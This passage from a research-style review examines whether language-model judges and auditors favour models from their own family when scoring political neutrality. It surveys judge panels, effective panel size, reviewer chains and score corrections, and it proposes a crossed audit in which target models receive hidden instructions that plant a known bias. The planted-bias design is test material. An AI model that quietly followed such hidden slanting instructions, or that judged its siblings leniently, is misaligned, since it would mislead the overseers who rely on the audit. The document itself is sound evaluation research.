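All four judges rated Wikipedia as the more neutral encyclopedia, but their agreement isn't conclusive, even though the judges are varied. Language models are commonly trained on Wikipedia, so all four may favor its wording and its idea of balance. That would also explain why the ratings barely changed when the researchers removed their definition of neutrality, which they had based on Wikipedia's policy.

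### Measuring shifts instead of positions

Fu and colleagues avoid some of these difficulties by measuring how much an answer changes, rather than its position, when the prompt describes the user as a political type, such as "Committed Conservatives", or includes the user's opinion. Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.7 were among the models that reacted most to the description, while Llama 3.3 and Mistral Small reacted most to the opinion. Across all 13 models, those more sensitive to one tended to be less sensitive to the other (rank correlation −0.76).

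The design somewhat supports the assumption that a judge's bias stays constant, because the judges see the news item and the target's answer but not the description of the user. They can't react to "Committed Conservatives" the way the judges in the nationality experiment reacted to "a person from China".

An uneven scale would still violate the assumption. Suppose a target moves 4 points to the right for one user and 4 to the left for another. A judge that exaggerates right-leaning answers by half would record shifts of 6 and 4 points. The PoliticsBench controls suggest this is possible, since the balanced answer was much closer to the left-leaning one than to the right-leaning one. Fu and colleagues found that the most responsive models moved up to 9 points to the right and 7 to the left. An uneven scale could contribute to that difference, but so could a starting position left of center,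 which leaves more room to move right. The correlation of −0.76 is less likely to be affected, because a distortion that affected every model alike would hardly change their order.

Favoritism could also make a judge's bias differ between conditions, since a judge that overlooks part of the slant in a model from its own family will understate the shift. Four of the 13 targets had a judge from their own family on the three-member panel, including two that judged themselves.

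One of the four, Qwen3-32B, hardly reacted to users' opinions. The gap between its movement to the right and its movement to the left was 1.1 points, compared with 10.3 for Llama 3.3. A lenient Qwen judge can't explain much of this difference. Even if that judge had recorded no movement at all, the other two judges would have averaged about 1.7 points.

Human ratings only moderately support the judges' scores. On 100 answers to prompts with both a description and an opinion, the average of the three judges' scores correlated at 0.63 with the human scores. The comparison covers positions rather than shifts, and the researchers don't report it separately for targets with a same-family judge on the panel.

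### The comparison that is missing

None of these audits directly tests whether a sibling judge makes a target look more neutral. Such a test would need a crossed design applied to political answers, with separate scores for each judge, and each existing study lacks at least one of these elements.

| Study | Text under judgment | Judges related to a target | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Poli-Bias* | Matched answers about countries | None | A sibling judge |
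| PoliticsBench | Role-play answers | Claude, GPT and Grok | Separate scores for each judge |
| Fu and colleagues | Comments on policy news | GPT-OSS, Gemma and Qwen | Separate scores for each judge and target |
| Germani and Spitale | Statements on disputed topics | All four, but only as authors | Siblings, and a measure of neutrality |
| Vlahos and colleagues | Articles about named politicians | Grok, the author of one source | A second family, and human ratings |

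PoliticsBench and the study by Fu and colleagues come closest to a crossed comparison, because their judges have already scored both related and unrelated targets. In PoliticsBench, Khetan and Khetan acknowledge a possible conflict of interest for Claude, which was both judge and target. The same concern applies to GPT and Grok, whose developers also had models in both roles. The paper reports only the average of the three judges' scores, so readers can't see whether each judge placed its own family closer to the center than the other two did. Releasing the separate scores would allow a crossed comparison without a new experiment.

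*Poli-Bias* could provide a stricter test, since its prompts are matched and the models' answers are available with the paper. Adding a Qwen judge and a Gemma judge would show whether each one finds less unequal treatment in its own family's answers. But the effect would have to be fairly large to stand out. GLM-4.7's scores for the seven models were 1.52 to 2.17 points higher than Claude's, although neither judge was related to any of the models. The gap between two judges can therefore vary by 0.65 points across models without any family tie. That is more than the gap Claude found for GPT-OSS-120B between countries in conflict or tension and the controls.

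## Ways to reduce same-family bias in an audit

### Leaving siblings out

The most direct remedy is to use no model from the target's family as auditor or judge. *Poli-Bias* did this for judging by having a Claude model score only other developers' models. This exclusion removes any leniency that depends on the family tie, whether it comes from recognition, familiar wording or something else. No study has measured how much this exclusion changes a neutrality score.

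The main drawback of using judges from other families is that scores become harder to compare. In an audit of Claude, GPT and Gemini models, none of the three developers can supply a judge that is unrelated to every target. Suppose a GPT judge scores the Claude models and a Claude judge scores the GPT models. If the GPT judge is more lenient with every model and passes 5 more pairs in every 100, the Claude models will look 5 points more even-handed than they should relative to the GPT models. Having both judges also score an unrelated target, such as a Mistral model, would reveal the difference in leniency.

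Developer names can also fail to show which models are related, since a judge may favor another company's model that was trained on the judge's answers. Awuni and colleagues recommend recording how predictable each answer is to each judge, which could flag such a pair even when nobody has disclosed the training. This takes one extra pass through the judge per answer and requires access to the judge's token probabilities.

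Easier changes to the judging task address narrower causes of bias. Scoring each criterion separately reduced self-preference in four models. Rewording answers can weaken a judge's preference for familiar wording, and hiding country names limits its reaction to nationality.

Neither exclusion nor these changes would correct a misplaced neutral point shared by judges from different developers. The three rival judges in PoliticsBench made nearly the same error on the balanced answer, so replacing one with another would have barely changed the result.

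### Panels and their effective size

The average of several judges might be closer to neutral than any single judge. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) made an early case for panels by replacing GPT-4 with three small models: Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. On three sets of factual questions, the panel agreed with human graders with a kappa of 0.76 to 0.91, compared with 0.63 to 0.84 for GPT-4. The panel cost seven to eight times less than GPT-4 Turbo.

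The panel also treated the tested models more equally than single judges did. On a harder set of questions, Verga and colleagues compared the accuracy scores each judge gave the models with the scores people gave them. The differences had a standard deviation of 2.2 points across models for the panel and 6.1 points for GPT-3.5, the most uneven judge.

Part of the three-model panel's lead over GPT-4 came from the prompt. Telling GPT-4 not to overthink raised its kappa with the human graders on one dataset from 0.63 to 0.73, close to the panel's 0.76. Cohere ran the study, makes one of the three judges, and supplied the human graders, although the graders didn't know which model had written each answer.

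Averaging helps only to the extent that judges make different errors. Suppose each of n judges has errors with variance σ², and any two judges' errors have a correlation of r. The variance of their average is σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, while m independent judges would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the panel's *effective size*:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

On forecasting questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at about 0.8. Three judges whose errors correlate at 0.8 count as 3 / 2.6 = 1.15 independent judges, and nine count as 9 / 7.4 = 1.22. Adding more such judges never raises the count above 1 / 0.8 = 1.25.

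*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* applied the formula to nine judges from seven families. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, and their answers were compared with the majority label of 100 people. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges counted as 2.18 effective votes. Keeping only the most accurate judge from each family lowered that to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same difficult items. Errors correlated only about 0.05 more between judges from the same family than between judges from different families, and the highest correlation, 0.60, was between a Claude and a Gemini model. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time.

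A larger panel of newer models did no better. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested 32 judges, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on the same kinds of task and found an effective size between 2.0 and 2.2. A different set of 32 judges, which labeled online comments as toxic or not, had an effective size of 1.7. Hossain and colleagues' ten judges did better, with an effective size of about 3.5, because their errors had an average correlation of only 0.21. But in up to 28% of their comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another only because the analysis ignored the judges' shared errors.

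Weighting the judges' votes helps little. In the nine-judge study, established methods recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors. Choosing judges that differ worked somewhat better. Li, Yu and Li started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced up to two of them with less accurate models that made different mistakes. A related measure of the panel's diversity rose by 25% to 56%, and accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 points. Choosing judges this way requires an answer key, which political essays don't have. Even a different kind of judge may not make different errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), ordinary language-model judges repeated nearly all the confident mistakes of a specialized "decision model".

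For political audits, the formula can also overestimate a panel's reliability. Correlation measures whether judges' errors rise and fall together across items, so it doesn't detect an error that is the same on every item. If nine judges all placed the neutral point 5 units too far left and their errors were otherwise independent, their effective size would be nine, but their average would still be off by 5 units.

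A panel still dilutes any favoritism from a judge in the same family as the model being evaluated, and it doesn't need to be large. Five judges provided 90% of the nine-judge panel's effective size for about half the price.

### A reviewer from another family

A second model can also check the first one's reasoning instead of voting alongside it. In *Chain-of-Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026), a second model reads a judge's full reasoning and verdict, then gives the final verdict. The paper calls this second model an auditor, but it reviews a judgment and never questions a target.

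The researchers added a potentially misleading cue to factual questions: a claim about what most people chose, an expert's endorsement, an irrelevant remark or the user's opinion. Each figure in the table is the percentage of correct verdicts on 200 questions.

| First judge and reviewer | Majority's choice | Expert's endorsement | Irrelevant remark | User's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B alone | 83.0 | 66.5 | 95.5 | 65.5 |
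| Qwen2.5-7B, then its sibling Qwen2.5-72B | 83.5 | 74.0 | 92.7 | 72.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, then GPT-4o | 88.7 | 82.8 | 94.0 | 64.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, then GLM-5 | 57.5 | 71.5 | 93.0 | 89.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, then MiniMax-M2.5 | 72.5 | 62.0 | 90.5 | 82.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, then DeepSeek-V3 | 41.5 | 58.5 | 79.0 | 69.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, then Kimi K2.5 | 40.0 | 50.0 | 80.5 | 71.5 |

GPT-4o outperformed the larger sibling on three of the four biases, although its small lead on irrelevant remarks could be chance. On the user's-opinion bias, GLM-5 was best and GPT-4o was worst. Coming from another family was not enough to make a reviewer better than the sibling, which beat the outside reviewers in 14 of the 20 comparisons. However, the sibling reviewed a smaller first judge than the outsiders did, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of family.

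Some reviewers did worse after reading the first judge's reasoning. Kimi K2.5 was right 87.5% of the time with the majority cue alone but only 40.0% of the time as a reviewer. An audit that brings in an outside judge should therefore have that judge score the transcript before it sees a same-family judge's verdict.

The case for outside reviewers is stronger on a task closer to political judging. When the models compared two open-ended answers and the user stated a preference, all five outside reviewers got more correct (45.0% to 53.0%) than the same-family reviewer (40.5%). Before review, the two first judges scored almost the same, at 25.5% and 24.0%. But GPT-4o scored 58.5% judging alone, so replacing Qwen would have worked better than reviewing it.

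Wang and colleagues also chose the reviewer separately for each bias, using a small set of labeled examples. This gave 88.4% accuracy on new factual questions, compared with 82.4% for always using GPT-4o. Using the method requires knowing in advance which bias is present, and the second model roughly doubles the response time. None of the four biases was favoritism toward answers from another model in the same family, so these gains are weak evidence of how much the method would help in a neutrality audit.

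### Correcting the scores

If every judge scores every target, researchers can estimate a judge's favoritism and subtract it instead of replacing the judge. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, set out a framework for this at the UK AI Security Institute. Each answer gets an underlying score,

φ = baseline + judge + target + (judge × target),

and a series of cutpoints converts φ into a mark from 1 to 10. The judge term captures general generosity, and the target term captures the general quality of a model's answers. The last term captures what one judge adds for one target, like the interaction γ in the study by Awuni and colleagues. Because the cutpoints needn't be evenly spaced, the step from 9 to 10 can be harder than the step from 5 to 6.

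The framework can also group judges, for instance into people and models. Each judge's estimate then draws partly on its group's average, which makes the estimates more stable for judges with few scores. An auditor could also group judges by model family.

An audit of even-handedness would need further terms in its statistical model, because a fixed bonus cancels when researchers subtract one essay's score from the other's. A target × side term would measure the target's unevenness, and a sibling × side term would measure how far a judge shifts its sibling's scores toward one side. Suppose outside judges find a gap of 2.0 points between a target's essays on the two sides, and the target's sibling finds a gap of 1.4. If the same judges differ by only 0.1 on unrelated targets, the estimated effect of the family tie would be about 0.5 points.

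Dubois and colleagues use simulated scores in all their examples, so how well this works on a real audit is unknown. Even in these examples, the evidence that a judge favored its own family's model was only suggestive, and they say a firm conclusion would take more data. The correction also can't remove an error that all the judges share. If every judge adds a point to essays for one side, the target × side term absorbs it, and the target looks slanted.

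Known answers would help with that. Kim and colleagues advise checking each pairing of judge and target against them. Let T be the true share of even-handed pairs, s the share of even-handed pairs that the judge passes, and f the share of uneven pairs that it passes. The reported score p is then sT + f(1 − T), so

T = (p − f) / (s − f).

Suppose a sibling judge passes 95% of a target's even-handed pairs and 40% of its uneven ones, and gives the target a score of 84%. The true score is (0.84 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40) = 80%. If the judge passes only 20% of an unrelated target's uneven pairs and researchers mistakenly use that figure instead of 40%, they get 85%. Each combination of judge and target therefore needs its own labeled examples. When a target is even-handed in 96% of cases, 250 labeled pairs contain only about 10 uneven ones from which to estimate how often the judge passes uneven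 pairs.

### Anchoring neutrality to people

All these corrections need a standard of neutrality from outside the panel. One approach, used in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), is to have the judge compare each answer with a left-wing and a right-wing reference answer and rate it from 1 to 5, where 3 is balanced. The verdict then depends less on the judge's own neutral point and more on the choice of reference answers. If the left-wing reference is at −8 and the right-wing one at +4 on a true scale where 0 is neutral, their midpoint is −2, which is left of neutral.

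Measuring slant with word counts avoids same-family bias because no model acts as a judge. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) measures slant by counting phrases that either Democrats or Republicans used more often than the other party in congressional speeches in 2021. Word counts don't measure the strength of an argument, however. They also suit open questions better than requests for one-sided essays, since an essay defending the Democrats' healthcare policy ought to contain Democratic phrases.

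People can judge both slant and quality, and a few of them may be as useful as a large panel of models. Li, Yu and Li found that the labels of 32 model judges matched the spread of human opinion about as well as the labels of two to four randomly chosen people would. On toxic comments, the panel did about as well as one or two people. They tested short classification tasks, not essays.

Human raters also disagree with each other. The two annotators whose labels Awuni and colleagues kept had a kappa of only 0.48 on ordinary chat answers, and raters could disagree more about politics. For example, Republican raters might score the Democratic healthcare essay 3 points above the Republican one because they find the defense of their own party weak, while Democratic raters score it 1 point below. If the two groups are weighted equally, the average gap is +1, which matches neither group's scores.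 If there are three Democratic raters for every Republican, the average is 0 and the target looks neutral. An audit should recruit equal numbers from both sides and report each group's gap separately.

Favoritism is easier to measure than neutrality because researchers don't have to decide which human raters are right. If the gap is 0.5 under a sibling judge and 1.5 under an outside judge, the judges differ by one point whichever raters are right. The raters matter when researchers want to know which judge is closer to the truth. In this example, the Democratic raters would agree more with the sibling judge and the Republican raters with the outside judge.

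### A proposed crossed audit

The design below would test directly whether a target model looks more neutral when models from its own family audit and judge it. It is an original proposal that nobody has run, and its numbers are illustrative.

Three developers each supply separate models for the auditor, judge and target, so no model judges its own text. A fourth developer supplies only a target, which is unrelated to every auditor and judge.

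Each target receives a hidden instruction that plants a bias of known size. On 40 of 50 political topics, the target must write an essay for each side with five supporting arguments. On the other 10, it must give one side's essay only three. Democrats get the shorter essay on five of these topics and Republicans on the other five. Human readers count the arguments to check that the target complied.

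Each of the three auditors writes 100 matched pairs of probes for each target without knowing which topics carry the bias. People write another 100 pairs that cover every topic twice, for a total of 400 pairs per target. All three judges score every pair without seeing model names. They score the two essays separately and also compare them directly in both orders, because leniency may show up in only one of these formats.

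The judges also score *calibration answers*, which are pairs of essays that were equally good before an editor deleted zero, one or two arguments on one side. Deleting text instead of rewriting it keeps the target's wording, so a judge that favors familiar wording can still do so. Five Democratic and five Republican raters score 300 pairs drawn from the conversations and the calibration answers.

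The results for one target might look like this. Each figure is the average gap the judge reports against the side with the shorter essays.

| | Outside judge | Sibling judge |
|---|---|---|
| Outside auditor | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Sibling auditor | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Having both judges score the same conversations isolates leniency in scoring. On the outside auditor's conversations, the sibling judge gives its sibling a score 0.20 points lower than the outside judge does. If it also scores the unrelated target 0.04 points lower, the remaining 0.16 points of leniency are specific to its sibling.

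Researchers can measure the effect of missing probes by having the same outside judge score each auditor's conversations. The gap is 0.40 points smaller in the sibling auditor's conversations. Some of that difference may arise because the sibling auditor is less skilled, so researchers again subtract its shortfall for the unrelated target. If that shortfall is 0.10 points, the remaining 0.30 points come from probes that the auditor fails to write for its sibling. Researchers could check this result without a judge by counting how many of the 10 biased topics each auditor uncovered.

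In the example, the two effects multiply. The sibling judge reports three quarters of the gap no matter which auditor wrote the probes. An audit that uses siblings as both auditor and judge reports a gap of 0.30 instead of 0.80.

Neither comparison can detect an error that all three judges share, so the audit uses the calibration answers and human raters for that. Suppose raters from both parties think that cutting two arguments is equally serious whichever side loses them. If every judge reports a larger gap when the cut hurts Democrats than when it hurts Republicans, the judges share an off-center neutral point.

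The judging would take 19,200 model calls. The human ratings would take about 250 hours at five minutes per pair and would probably cost more. If the difference between two judges' gaps has a standard deviation of 1 point across pairs, 400 pairs per target give a margin of error of about 0.14 points, barely small enough to detect leniency of 0.16 points.

Adding families would be more valuable than adding pairs. *Poli-Bias* showed that the gap between two judges can vary considerably from target to target even without a family tie. The proposed audit covers three families, so it has only three estimates of the sibling effect, and one unusual pairing could produce most of the average.

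A missing argument is also easier to notice than a grudging tone, so a judge that catches every planted omission might still overlook the slant that a model from its own family shows without hidden instructions. The audit should therefore include answers the targets give without such instructions, and use the pairs that raters from both parties find uneven.
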